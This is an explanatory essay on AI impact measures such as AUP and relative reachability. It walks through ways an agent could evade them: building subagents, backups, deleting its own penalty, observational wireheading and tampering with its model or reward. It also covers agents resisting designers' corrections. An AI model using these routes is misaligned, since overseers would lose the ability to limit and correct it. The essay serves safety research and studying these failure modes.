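Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020), a post on how a subagent could become powerful, describes a robot that gets a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. One wall has an alcove every three squares, alternately one and two squares deep, and each alcove contains a glowing square. Once the robot reaches a glowing square, it can teleport anywhere from then on. Teleporting represents becoming very powerful, which the designers want to prevent.

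In this example, robots can't reach the red button on foot and have to teleport there from a glowing square. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for being on the red button, so the robot's ability to earn it depends on its distance from a glowing square. At the start, the nearest one is two moves away and teleporting takes a third, so with γ at 0.9 its ability is 0.9³, or 0.73. A step towards the glowing square raises this to 0.81 and a step away lowers it to 0.66, and AUP penalizes both. With a high enough λ, the robot stays exactly two moves from a glowing square all the way down the corridor, zigzagging because the alcoves differ in depth. It then presses the blue button without having become more powerful.

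Now suppose there are spare parts within the robot's reach. The robot builds a subagent in the square beside it. The robot stays two moves from the nearest glowing square throughout, and walking there itself is still its fastest way to the red button, so its measured ability stays at 0.73 and the penalty is 0. Once the subagent is running, the robot stands idle forever. The subagent walks to the alcove and teleports to the blue button, which takes three turns. Building the subagent is worthwhile if the construction and these three turns together take less time than the walk down the corridor.

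In this world, the reward is given when any robot is on the blue button. Armstrong noted that if the first robot itself had to be there, the subagent could disable it and carry it to the button.

Armstrong explained to a reader that the subagent can have exactly the same goal as its builder, including the penalty. The penalty in the copied goal still refers to the builder's abilities, so the subagent can gain any amount of power as long as it keeps the builder's abilities steady, and the builder will cooperate. Another reader traced the loophole to how the builder calculates Q\*. The builder does the calculation as if its own goal were different, but it treats the subagent as a known part of the world, which it can program to react suitably to that hypothetical change. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the explanation.

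### Standing idle afterwards

The stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, so once the subagent is running, an idle builder incurs no penalty no matter what the subagent does. The builder can be penalized only for the steps up to the subagent's activation.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how to avoid a penalty for those steps too. The builder assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to do nothing for its first two turns and whatever it likes after that, and then attaches the legs. During those two turns, the subagent can't help or hinder a builder that sets off for the red button, so the builder's measured ability doesn't change at activation, the last moment that matters. In a more complicated world, the subagent would have to help or hinder the builder by just the right amount if the builder set off for the button, and could ignore the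 builder otherwise.

A rollout makes this harder because it simulates more than one step ahead, but whether it works depends on what the builder does in the simulated futures. If designers simulate a builder that keeps spinning round, the subagent can follow a rule of preserving the builder's abilities while the builder spins and doing anything once it stops. The subagent then behaves well in the simulation, but the real builder is standing still, so the rule lets the real subagent do anything.

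The inaction rollouts in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds don't have this weakness. The simulated builder and the real one both stand idle, so the subagent cannot tell the two situations apart. If its later behaviour would change the builder's abilities, the penalty for activating it includes that change. Armstrong concluded that once the subagent exists, the comparison in effect works like an inaction baseline.

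### Giving up control

Under the inaction baseline, the comparison world contains no working subagent, so a builder cannot avoid a penalty just by standing idle after building one. But if the penalty counts only gains in ability, the builder can still use a subagent without being penalized. In the earlier corridor, the blue button was nine moves away by a short route past the red button and 28 moves away by a winding one. A builder eight moves from the red button can stay at home and send a subagent down the short route. When the subagent is one move from the red button, its value for the auxiliary reward is 0.9. The builder's own value is still 0.43, as in the baseline, so the penalty is 0.

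This works only if the builder cannot give the subagent orders. If the builder could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, the best policy for the auxiliary reward would be to shout. The builder's ability would then be 0.9 and the penalty 0.47, because anything a fully obedient subagent can do counts as something the builder can do. The subagent's program must also be permanent, because a builder that could rewrite it at the last minute would have the same power as one that could shout.

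The penalty could include the subagent's abilities, but the designers would first have to define what a subagent is and which policies it could have followed. Armstrong's counterexample is a boulder that the robot sets rolling down the short corridor. When the boulder passes the red button, it makes no sense to ask how well it could press the button if it tried, because its momentum carries it straight on. Much the same is true of a subagent that can only walk straight ahead, except that its program keeps it on course.

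Building a subagent can be the best plan even when construction incurs a small penalty. Suppose there is no one-way door in front of the blue button. The last few squares before that button are fewer than eight moves from the red button, so a robot that walks there gains ability whichever corridor it takes. A robot that stays at home and sends a subagent gains none.

The penalty still restricts the subagent. If the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, a subagent heading that way will press it, so the builder can earn the auxiliary reward by waiting. This raises the builder's measured ability, and the penalty applies. The subagent therefore has to take the winding corridor, but unlike its builder, it can pass close to the red button on the way. Like the robot that disabled its ability to turn, it is banned only from pressing the button.

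Penalties on lost ability are harder to avoid by building a subagent. Armstrong tests them in a world where the red button is 15 moves away, so the builder's ability is 0.21. The only legs available for the subagent are the builder's own, and if the builder gives them up, it can no longer reach the button. An independent subagent could prevent a penalty for a while by heading for the red button itself, but the button gives its reward only once. After that, the builder's ability is 0 and the penalties begin.

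The builder can't walk, but it could order an obedient subagent onto the red button. It then orders the subagent to the blue button instead. This doesn't defeat the purpose of the penalty, because the builder keeps its ability to get the red button pressed.

AUP counts both gains and losses in ability, so the builder needs some control over the subagent, but not too much. For example, the subagent could take the only pair of legs, stay within eight moves of the red button, and promise to get there exactly eight turns after any order, which would keep the builder's ability at 0.43. In the extreme case, the builder is shut inside the subagent, which has promised to obey certain orders that the builder will never give. Together, the two are much like the original agent with fewer restrictions.

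### Which penalties survive

Armstrong's mathematics explains the pattern with three quantities. For any auxiliary reward, and with all three measured from the same state:

what the pair will actually earn ≤ what the builder could earn ≤ what the pair could earn

The first inequality holds because the builder's best policy is at least as good as the one it follows. The second holds because two agents that are both free to pursue a goal can do at least as well as one agent whose partner has a fixed program. When the subagent is about to walk past the red button, the three values are 0, 0.43 and 0.9.

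An indexical penalty measures only the middle value. If it discourages losses, it keeps the middle value up, and the pair's ability can't be lower than that value. If it discourages gains, it keeps the middle value down, which limits what the pair will actually earn, but the pair's ability can be far higher.

The table gives Armstrong's results for the three main measures.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does the subagent neutralise a stepwise baseline? | Does it neutralise an inaction baseline? |
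|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The answers for the stepwise baseline assume that no rollout simulates an idle builder. With such a rollout, the last column applies.

Under the inaction baseline, "twenty billion questions" still works when an agent builds a subagent, because the penalty isn't indexical. If the subagent changes the air pressure in Dhaka, the penalty is the same as if its builder had done it. An agent might still build a subagent far away, where its effects wouldn't change any of the listed variables, but it might want to go there itself for the same reason. Relative reachability still works because it penalizes only losses of reachability. If a subagent smashes a vase, its builder can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

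The inequalities show why AUP doesn't avoid the problem even with the inaction baseline. Krakovna at first suspected that the stepwise baseline caused the problem, and expected AUP with the inaction baseline to avoid it as relative reachability does. Choosing different auxiliary rewards wouldn't help either. With one reward for each state, AUP would measure the same abilities as relative reachability, but a subagent could still evade the part of the penalty that counts gains.

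Armstrong regretted that relative reachability held up better than AUP. AUP was supposed to keep an agent from gaining power, and a subagent undermines that part of it. Relative reachability holds up partly because it had a narrower aim and never penalized gains in power.

### Creating a successor and being one

Turner had considered this kind of evasion before proposing AUP. If a measure counts everything that happens, the agent has a reason to stop other agents from doing things. If it leaves out what other agents do, the agent has a reason to get them to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. AUP seemed to avoid both problems because it measures abilities rather than blame. Turner therefore claimed in 2018 that creating a powerful successor would be about as impactful as being one.

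In a comment on the proposal, a reader called Gurkenglas wrote that an agent could pass its power to a subagent in a way that swapping the agent's goal for another would not reveal. Armstrong pressed a similar objection. Turner replied that a successor beyond the agent's control would get in the agent's way and lower its ability to achieve other goals, while a successor it could take over would raise that ability. AUP would penalize either change.

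Turner's claim leaves out a successor designed neither to lower its builder's ability nor to raise it. In the corridor, a subagent that permanently blocked the way to the red button would lower the builder's ability from 0.43 to 0, and an obedient one beside the button would raise it to 0.9. Armstrong's subagent leaves it at 0.43. The claim is reasonable for a successor that ignores its builder, since a machine turning the planet into paperclips would prevent most other goals from being achieved, but it does not hold for one that adjusts its behaviour to what its builder does.

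When Armstrong published the teleporter example, Turner agreed that an agent could make the formal measure of its power stop matching its real power, and called this the main open problem for impact measures. Turner thought a better design could solve it without specifying human values. One reader doubted that any short formula would be enough, and gave the example of a couple whose son breaks a vase. The reader said that who is responsible depends on many things, including the son's age. Turner answered that responsibility was irrelevant to measuring impact.

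### The backup AI

Measures that aren't indexical can also fail when there is a second agent. Arbital describes a problem that Armstrong noticed, in which two AIs have the same task and either will do all of it if the other does nothing. Each AI measures its impact against what would happen if it did nothing. Since the other AI would then do almost exactly the same things in its place, each concludes that it has almost no impact, even though together they have a large one.

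The same thing can happen with two box-carrying robots and a vase. If one robot stays idle, the other takes the straight path and breaks the vase. The vase ends up broken whether or not either robot acts, so the deviation d is 0 for both, although d is 1 when the baseline is a room in which neither robot acts.

An agent could arrange this for itself by building a backup during its first task. The two then carry out the steps that the agent would otherwise have carried out alone, so the backup seems to add no impact. When the second task begins, there are two agents, and each can count on the other to do the work if it doesn't. This is consistent with Armstrong's table, where the inaction baseline starts before the subagent exists. The problem arises when the baseline restarts with each task, or when somebody else built the other agent.

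The designers could penalize the first agent for its backup's effect on later tasks. But the agent would then try to minimize its impact across tasks, which creates new incentives. Arbital suggests that it might influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact, or build something to steady the weather so that its later actions would disturb the weather less.

### Measuring the agent's own goal

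Turner's main reply to the subagent problem, in 2020, was to drop the auxiliary rewards and measure the agent's ability to earn its own reward R. An agent usually seeks power to do better at its own goal, and this version counts that improvement even if the agent's other abilities stay the same. If a subagent kept the penalty at zero by limiting its builder's ability to earn R, it would also limit the reward the builder wanted.

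Turner adjusted the formula in several steps and arrived at equation 5:

penalty(s,a) = λ · max(E[V\*(s′)] − E[V\*(s″)], 0) / (V\*(s) − Q\*(s,∅))

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, s″ is the state that follows doing nothing, and E is the expected value. V\* and Q\* now refer to the agent's own reward. The numerator leaves out the agent's immediate reward, because the aim is to penalize the agent for becoming more able to earn reward later, not for earning it now. It also ignores decreases in this ability, because cautious plans often make the agent less able to maximize R, and Turner didn't want to discourage them.

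The denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for one step. Turner included it because a very capable agent's ability may hardly change in absolute terms, whatever it does, as in the case of the shutdown planned for five minutes' time. Both the numerator and the denominator are then tiny, and the penalty doesn't vanish. (If the denominator is exactly zero, doing nothing is already the best action, and the agent does nothing.)

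In the vase example with γ at 0.9, the robot is three moves from the far side, so V\* is 0.81, and idling for a step would reduce this to 0.729. Stepping forward takes the robot to a state worth 0.9, while doing nothing leaves it in one worth 0.81. The numerator is therefore 0.09 and the denominator is 0.081, which gives a penalty of about 1.1λ. The second step has the same penalty. The last step has none, because once the robot collects the reward there is nothing more to collect.

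Whenever neither the best action nor idling brings an immediate reward, the penalty for the best action is λ/γ. The penalty is the same whether that action is taking a step across an empty floor or interfering with the off-switch. The formula therefore limits how efficiently the agent can pursue its goal, and limits its power only indirectly.

Turner checked the formula in Correction, the gridworld in which the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. With the earlier version, which had no rollouts, the agent disabled the switch when λ was 1 or less. With equation 5, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less, because the new penalty applied on the way to the goal, while the old one applied mainly when the agent finished the level. At λ = 0.125, eight steps with a penalty of about λ each would cancel the reward of 1.

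This is weak evidence that the agent recognises a threat to the switch. Doing nothing is the correct behaviour in Correction, and a penalty on every efficient step towards the goal would produce it even if the agent recognised no such threat. Turner left open whether the formula would encourage usefully mild behaviour in richer worlds.

### A subagent that wastes one turn

A subagent can defeat equation 5 too. A commenter called Ofer first noticed the problem, and Armstrong described how the subagent would work. Once the subagent exists, the agent that built it can do nothing and incur no further penalties. The agent's difficulty is building the subagent without becoming more able to earn R.

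Suppose the subagent takes three turns to build and needs five more to earn the reward. The builder programs it to waste a turn if it is ready on time, by restraining the builder for that turn, but to start at once if it is ready a turn late:

| | Turns spent building or pausing | Turns wasted | Turns to earn the reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder keeps working | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Builder pauses once | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

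The reward arrives at the same time either way, so another turn of building leaves the agent no better off than pausing, and the numerator is 0. The plan costs the builder one turn, which is a low price for a subagent that can then pursue R without any penalty. (It has to fall slightly short of the best available plan. If it were the best, pausing would be equally good, and the agent would have to do nothing.)

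Turner listed this as an unsolved problem. None of the other changes had fixed it, which Turner accepted as some evidence that it was hard. But people had often announced fatal flaws in AUP that turned out to be fixable design choices, and Turner expected the same here. Using the agent's own reward had closed many loopholes, so the remaining weakness was in how the formula measured inaction. Turner also asked why an agent would build an all-powerful subagent when there might be easier ways to avoid a penalty, but worried that the agent would still have a reason to smooth out small changes in its ability and commit itself to doing nothing as soon as possible.

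### What the agent's own reward leaves out

Krakovna objected that the new version no longer measured side effects. Random auxiliary rewards cover many outcomes, so some are likely to depend on things people care about. The agent's own reward usually doesn't depend on those things, which is why an impact measure is needed.

Breaking the vase doesn't change how quickly the robot can reach the far side, so equation 5 adds nothing to the penalty for breaking it. The penalty even makes the detour less attractive. On the straight path, two steps incur a penalty, and the discounted total is 0.81 − 2.1λ. On the detour, the first step aside incurs no penalty because it takes the robot off the best route, but the next three do, for a total of about 0.66 − 2.7λ. The robot therefore breaks the vase unless λ is so high that it doesn't cross the room at all.

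Krakovna gave a more serious example, an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally lets one escape, the resulting pandemic might kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. Equation 5 would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

Turner agreed that the new version was unsuitable for avoiding side effects in worlds such as SafeLife. That version was meant for extremely intelligent agents, and rested on Turner's conjecture that if such an agent causes a catastrophe, it will usually be because it sought power. As long as people had power over it, such an agent might avoid breaking vases to stay out of trouble. Krakovna wasn't convinced, because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can all happen without anyone trying to take over the world.

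Krakovna also expected the penalty to work directly against the task, so that the agent would either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ. To test this, Krakovna suggested an environment with three options: put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. With a good measure, the agent should put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world at some value of λ, and not switch straight from taking over the world to doing nothing. The off-switch gridworld can't show this because it has no harmless way to finish the task.

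Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought auxiliary rewards were valuable because they gave a fairly good estimate of power, which failed only in strange circumstances or when an agent was actively trying to distort it. Removing them lost most of that benefit and left an instruction to pursue R but not in the long term. Shah said simpler methods for making an agent try less hard would have the same effect.

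Shah also questioned the idea behind the formula. An agent pursuing a goal over time has to put itself in a better position to achieve it, so it isn't clear what it would mean to pursue the goal without doing that. Turner compared the agent to a factory manager whose boss wants plenty of paperclips this month but will fire the manager for upgrading the machines or increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that caused fewer defects. The boss could use judgement in each case, but the formula depends only on V\*.

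Turner later agreed that equation 5 penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective, and came to think that measuring average ability across many goals gives more sensible incentives. Turner still hoped to penalize an agent for becoming better able to pursue its own goal, but doubted that a simple formula could do this. Measuring ability across many goals again would restore some protection for the vase, but it would also reopen the loophole in the teleporter world.

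## Changing the goal, the penalty or the model behind it

An agent that can build a subagent can probably also open the file that holds its own reward formula. Suppose the box-carrying robot deletes the term "− λ · d(s, s′)" from that file before it sets off. Nothing in the room changes, so a penalty that compares only the vase and the door scores the deletion 0.

AUP also gives the deletion a penalty of 0, because the robot still has the same arm, battery and room afterward, and therefore the same Q\* values. Inaction rollouts don't help, because they simulate the robot standing idle after the deletion, when it breaks nothing. The robot would have been penalized for breaking the vase a few steps later, but by then it has already deleted the penalty.

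"Twenty billion questions" is a partial exception. If the AI foresees that it will break things once the penalty is gone, the measure counts those breakages from the start, as it did with the emptied bank account, but it still doesn't count the deletion itself.

In 2018, Turner treated AUP's neutrality about goals as an advantage. The details of an agent's own goal don't affect how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, so AUP gives the agent no reason to prevent its designers from changing its goal. But AUP also gives the agent no reason to avoid changing the goal itself. Only the way the robot values a future without a penalty could stop it from deleting the penalty.

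### Three ways to value a changed future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied this with a model in which self-modification is as easy as possible. Every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time, at no cost. They compare three types of agent:

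- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts that a new policy would choose its later actions.

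In the vase example with λ at 1, the detour is worth 0.66. The straight path is worth 0.81 without the penalty and −0.09 with it. If deleting the penalty takes no time, the three types of robot value their options as follows:

| Robot | Keeps the penalty | Deletes the penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.66 | 0.81 | Deletes it |
| Ignorant | 0.66 | 0.66 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.66 | −0.09 | Keeps it |

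The hedonistic robot deletes the penalty because the vase will then no longer count. It could do even better by adopting a goal that scores 1 at every step whatever happens, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10. Everitt and colleagues proved that a change of this kind is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface exploits a bug by submitting a command, instead of a move, that sets its utility function to 1. From then on, it only has to keep anyone from changing the function back.

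The ignorant robot expects to take the detour whether or not it deletes the penalty, because it doesn't predict that the deletion would change its choices. It has no reason to delete the penalty, but it might do so by accident while clearing out old files. The realistic robot predicts that it would break the vase after deleting the penalty, which is a reason against the deletion under its current goal.

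According to the main theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original goal. The proof shows that at each step, if the agent has acted optimally so far, switching to a policy that would respond badly to something it might observe has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. The agent therefore doesn't switch. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a new policy may contain bad instructions for the others.

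Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. The proof showed that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. The later theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

If the theorem applies, designers don't need to penalize self-modification. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage because some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that does the same calculation faster, and a rule that allowed only those would be hard to write. The internal exemption would then be harmless for changes to the agent's code or goal, provided the impact penalty is part of the utility function the agent uses to judge its future. The theorem wouldn't protect a separate filter that rejects high-impact plans, because an agent whose goal gives the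 filter no value has no reason to keep it.

The theorem also requires an agent that always picks the best action, the same idealisation that prevented AUP from counting a better planning program as an impact. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines four kinds of imperfection. Slightly wrong values, an inaccurate model of the world and the wrong discount factor all cause misalignment that doesn't grow over time. But if the agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, the misalignment may grow exponentially. For example, if an error of 0.01 grew by half with every rewrite, it would exceed 0.5 after ten rewrites.

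### Keeping the penalty from the designers

A realistic agent also has a reason to protect its penalty from the people who set it. Suppose a robot with λ at 1 learns that its designers, who are still tuning the penalty, are about to lower λ to 0.1. With the lower λ, it would take the straight path and break the vase. That outcome is worth −0.09 by its present goal, compared with 0.66 if λ stays at 1, so the robot would give up as much as 0.75 to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction among the drawbacks of realistic agents, and add that such agents may modify themselves so that they no longer learn or explore.

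In this situation ignorance can be useful. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a gridworld in which the reward function wrongly pays for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares. The paper works out what three types of optimal agent would do:

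| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to pay for both, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Passes the user and collects diamonds, as intended |

The third agent plans as if it would keep pursuing its current goal, so it has no reason to avoid a correction or to make a change of its own. But it also won't guard its reward function against accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more.

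The result requires the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a homeowner allows only robots with a high λ near the china cabinet, λ determines where the robot can go, so even the third type of agent has a reason to change it.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gets a similar result by making the agent short-sighted. The transformed goal rewards each action with its long-run value under the original goal, calculated as if the agent refused all updates. The goal also adds a small bonus if the agent accepts updates. The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards. In the vase example, the first step of the detour earns 0.66 plus the bonus even if the designers are about to lower λ, so the robot takes that step and lets them edit the file. Hudson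 reports that the method made agents accept updates in gridworlds, and that it worked with language models when applied through their prompts.

### When the baseline moves

A realistic agent keeps its penalty because it expects to go on counting the same things as impact. That expectation can be wrong if the baseline restarts while the agent is carrying out a plan. For example, suppose the shopping robot's plan has three steps: open the front door, fetch the groceries and close the door. Fetching the groceries earns a reward of 1, and closing the door earns 0.1 because it saves heat. The penalty is 0.5 if the door ends up different from the baseline, and there is no discounting.

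One penalty compares the robot's whole remaining plan with doing nothing from now on, like the short-window compromise that Naiff and Goel suggested. Another penalty treats each action separately, as AUP does. The values of the two plans are:

| Penalty | Door left open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, calculated at step 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Whole plan, calculated at step 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Each action separately, calculated at either step | 0.5 | 0.1 |

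With the whole-plan penalty, the robot at first plans to close the door, because the baseline at step 1 is a closed door. By step 3, doing nothing would leave the door open, so the baseline is now an open door. Closing the door would earn 0.1 but incur a penalty of 0.5, so the robot leaves it open.

A realistic robot predicts this at step 1. By its present standard, it will get 0.5 if it keeps the penalty. If it deletes the penalty before step 3, it will close the door for the extra 0.1 and get 1.1. It would therefore give up as much as 0.6 to have the penalty deleted by then, and anyone who could edit the file could demand up to that much in return for deleting it.

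This is goal tampering by Hudson's definition. The test takes every future in which the agent has changed its goal and caps its value at what that future would be worth with the goal unchanged. If the cap alters the agent's best action, the goal gives the agent a reason to tamper. Here the cap reduces 1.1 to 0.5, so the agent no longer gains anything by deleting the penalty.

The robot could also get 1.1 by permanently setting the baseline to a closed door. That would be safer than deleting the penalty, which also removes the protection for the vase on the next errand. But the next errand lies outside the three-step window, so both changes score the same in the robot's calculation.

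### Turner's consistency theorem

Turner designed the 2018 version of AUP to avoid this kind of disagreement by penalizing each action separately. In the shopping example, opening and closing the door each incur a penalty of 0.5. The robot prefers to leave the door open whether it does the calculation at step 1 or step 3, so it has no reason to delete the penalty.

Turner proved that, in general, an agent expects to give a plan the same value at every point in the plan. The proof requires that the scale dividing the penalty stay constant and that the agent carry the penalties it has already incurred into its later calculations. Turner argued informally that recalculating the scale at each step would also keep the plan's expected value consistent, because an agent never expects its model of the world to change in a particular direction. Penalizing the difference a whole plan makes would not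 keep it consistent.

A whole-plan penalty encourages the robot to plan on closing the door, but also gives it a reason to delete the penalty. Separate penalties remove that reason, but the robot then leaves the door open.

The theorem applies within one epoch, the period for which the agent plans. When the epoch ends, past penalties reset, and the agent gives no weight to anything later. At that point it has no reason to delete the penalty, but no reason to protect it either. This hardly matters if an epoch lasts a century, as Turner imagined, but it matters more for an agent that plans one task at a time.

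The theorem also leaves open the problem that Armstrong traced to the penalty's maximum over the agent's own policies. When the robot in the corridor disables its ability to turn, it changes the set of policies over which the formula takes a maximum, without editing the formula itself. Turner's theorem still holds, because a plan that starts with disabling the turn has the same value throughout and is better than the other plans.

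However, the theorem about realistic agents does not apply here. It assumes that the utility of a history depends only on what the agent did in the world and what it observed, not on how it modified itself. AUP breaks this assumption if disabling the turn counts as a self-modification, because the same walk past the red button then incurs a penalty for one robot and none for the other. A realistic agent would keep the AUP formula but might still modify itself in ways that reduce what the formula measures.

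### Changing what the penalty is based on

An agent can also tamper with the formula's inputs without changing the formula. In a second gridworld from Everitt and colleagues, the agent earns rewards for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. If a side-effect penalty were based on the camera, an agent could similarly use a picture of an unbroken vase. The 2016 theorem shows that a realistic agent won't change its utility function, but the agent might still change the observations that the function scores.

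Turner called one version of this observational wireheading. The agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and displays whatever observations keep its attainable utility for that goal constant. It can then pursue its own goal without changing its measured abilities.

In the earlier example with three auxiliary rewards, breaking the vase reduced one reward from 5 to 0 and raised another from 3 to 3.5. A screen showing an intact vase could keep the first at 5, but it couldn't keep the second at 3, because Q\* is a maximum and the robot could still earn 3.5 by looking away. A device that also hid gains would have to be one the robot couldn't escape, such as goggles locked over its camera. Turner's defence was the intent check, which should block the device because building it doesn't help with the robot's own goal.

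Hibbard proposed a different defence against false observations. The agent infers a model of its environment from everything it has seen and done, then computes utility from that model. A robot that sticks a picture over its lens will still remember breaking the vase, so its model should contain a broken vase.

But the agent may then have a reason to tamper with the model. Impact measures are especially vulnerable to this because the agent's model predicts both the baseline and the result of acting. Naiff and Goel assume in a footnote that the agent doesn't tamper with its model to cheat itself. Elsewhere in the review, they argue that the agent has even more incentive to tamper with its model than with a reward signal, because tampering with the model helps it achieve goals in the real world. For example, a robot that edits its model to predict that vases bounce can take the straight path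 and deliver the box sooner, whereas one that fakes its reward signal gets a high reward without moving the box.

Whether the robot makes that edit depends on which model it uses to judge the result. If it aims only for a high score and expects its future model to calculate the penalty, the edit raises its score from 0.66 to 0.81. If it uses its present model, it predicts a broken vase and a score of −0.09. So the distinction between hedonistic and realistic agents matters for models as well as goals.

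Everitt and colleagues found that an agent which judges the future in the second way may have a reason to preserve its model, which can be a problem when the designers want to improve it. Suppose the model stores its belief about the vase as two numbers, 0.9 and 0.1, and the penalty uses the first as the probability that the vase is whole. Further training could swap the numbers without changing what the robot believes, and the penalty would then treat a whole vase as probably broken. The robot could avoid this by resisting the training or by updating the penalty to match the new model. An agent that ignores how changes to its model affect its later choices has no reason to preserve the model or to corrupt it.

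This work is about rewards in general and leaves side effects to future research. Naiff and Goel found little work connecting model tampering to impact measures. The argument that an agent would protect the model behind its penalty therefore extends results about other goals, and it has the same weakness whenever the penalty depends on the agent's own options.

### Checking changes before accepting them

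*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method. The method treats each new experience as a possible modification, since learning from it may change what the agent values. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method forecasts how the agent's policy would develop with and without learning from it. It scores both policies with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and accepts the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

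If those scores are always within ε of the policy's true performance, accepting an experience makes the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε. The bound applies to one decision at a time, so it doesn't by itself prevent many small losses from adding up.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, all with loopholes in the reward. In one gridworld, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty square gives a reward of 5 each time something presses it. Ordinary learning agents exploited the loopholes. Agents using the new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

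The method needs some initial experience in which the agent doesn't exploit loopholes, or the agent can't tell real progress from a trick. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this experience in versions with the loophole removed. For another gridworld, where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, they gave the agent a model of the world without the illusion. The results are good evidence that an agent can use its current values to reject harmful changes, but they don't show that it would keep its own model accurate. None of the tasks used an impact penalty.

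Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, identify another danger, which they call the utility-learning tension. An agent may accept a change because it improves results on current evidence, even though the change makes the agent less able to learn from later evidence. Their example is an agent that fits a curve to data and keeps adding terms to the formula. Each addition may improve the fit, but with no limit on the number of terms, the agent could fit any finite set of examples without learning the pattern behind them.

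They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn only if there is a limit on the capacity of the whole set of models it could reach. Capacity here is roughly how many examples a set of models can fit, however those examples are labelled.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to safety training. It argues that human feedback and similar corrections are learning signals, so they become ineffective if an agent's changes to itself leave it unable to generalise from them. A robot corrected for breaking twenty vases might learn to avoid those twenty and still break the next one. Its designers could lose the ability to teach it what the penalty should cover, even if the penalty formula stayed the same.

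To keep an agent able to learn, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it reduces error on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the new models within a capacity limit fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a fixed amount, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 0.30, the lowest possible error is 0.10 and each change must remove at least 0.02, the agent can make at most ten changes.

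The guarantee holds only while the tests stay in force. An agent that could gain by weakening them might do so, and a second set of tests to protect the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests impossible to alter, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring every change to the tests to preserve the capacity limit. They don't claim to have solved this regress. An impact penalty in a file that the agent can edit needs the same kind of protection, unless the agent's goal gives it a reason to leave the file alone.

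## Repairs: a wider boundary, or measuring other people's abilities

A robot can escape the AUP penalty by building an independent subagent, because the penalty measures only what the robot itself could achieve. Designers could count the subagent as part of the robot, which widens the agent boundary, the measure's dividing line between the agent and the world. Or they could measure the abilities of the people around the robot instead of the robot's own.

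### An agent made of the same stuff as the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why the boundary is hard to draw. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so it is always clear where he ends and the game begins. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is made of the same pieces as everything around her, she can change herself, and she has nothing like a screen or a controller.

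Demski and Garrabrant point out that most theories of rational agents describe Alexei. The AUP formulas do too, since they assume a fixed set of actions going out and observations coming in. A robot that can edit its own memory is more like Emmy.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already proposed a formal measure of intelligence for agents of Emmy's kind. In its set-up, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and space. Exempting internal changes makes little sense here, because the agent's memory is part of the environment. But a penalty on every change to the environment would cover every thought, the problem that began the argument from thinking, so someone still has to specify which parts of the environment are the agent.

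Embedding also creates a problem for the baseline. Suppose the robot reads its own code and concludes that it is certain to cross the room. The probability that it stays idle is then zero, so calculating the expected outcome of staying idle requires dividing by zero. Armstrong and Levinstein avoided a similar problem by giving their start signal a tiny chance of failing.

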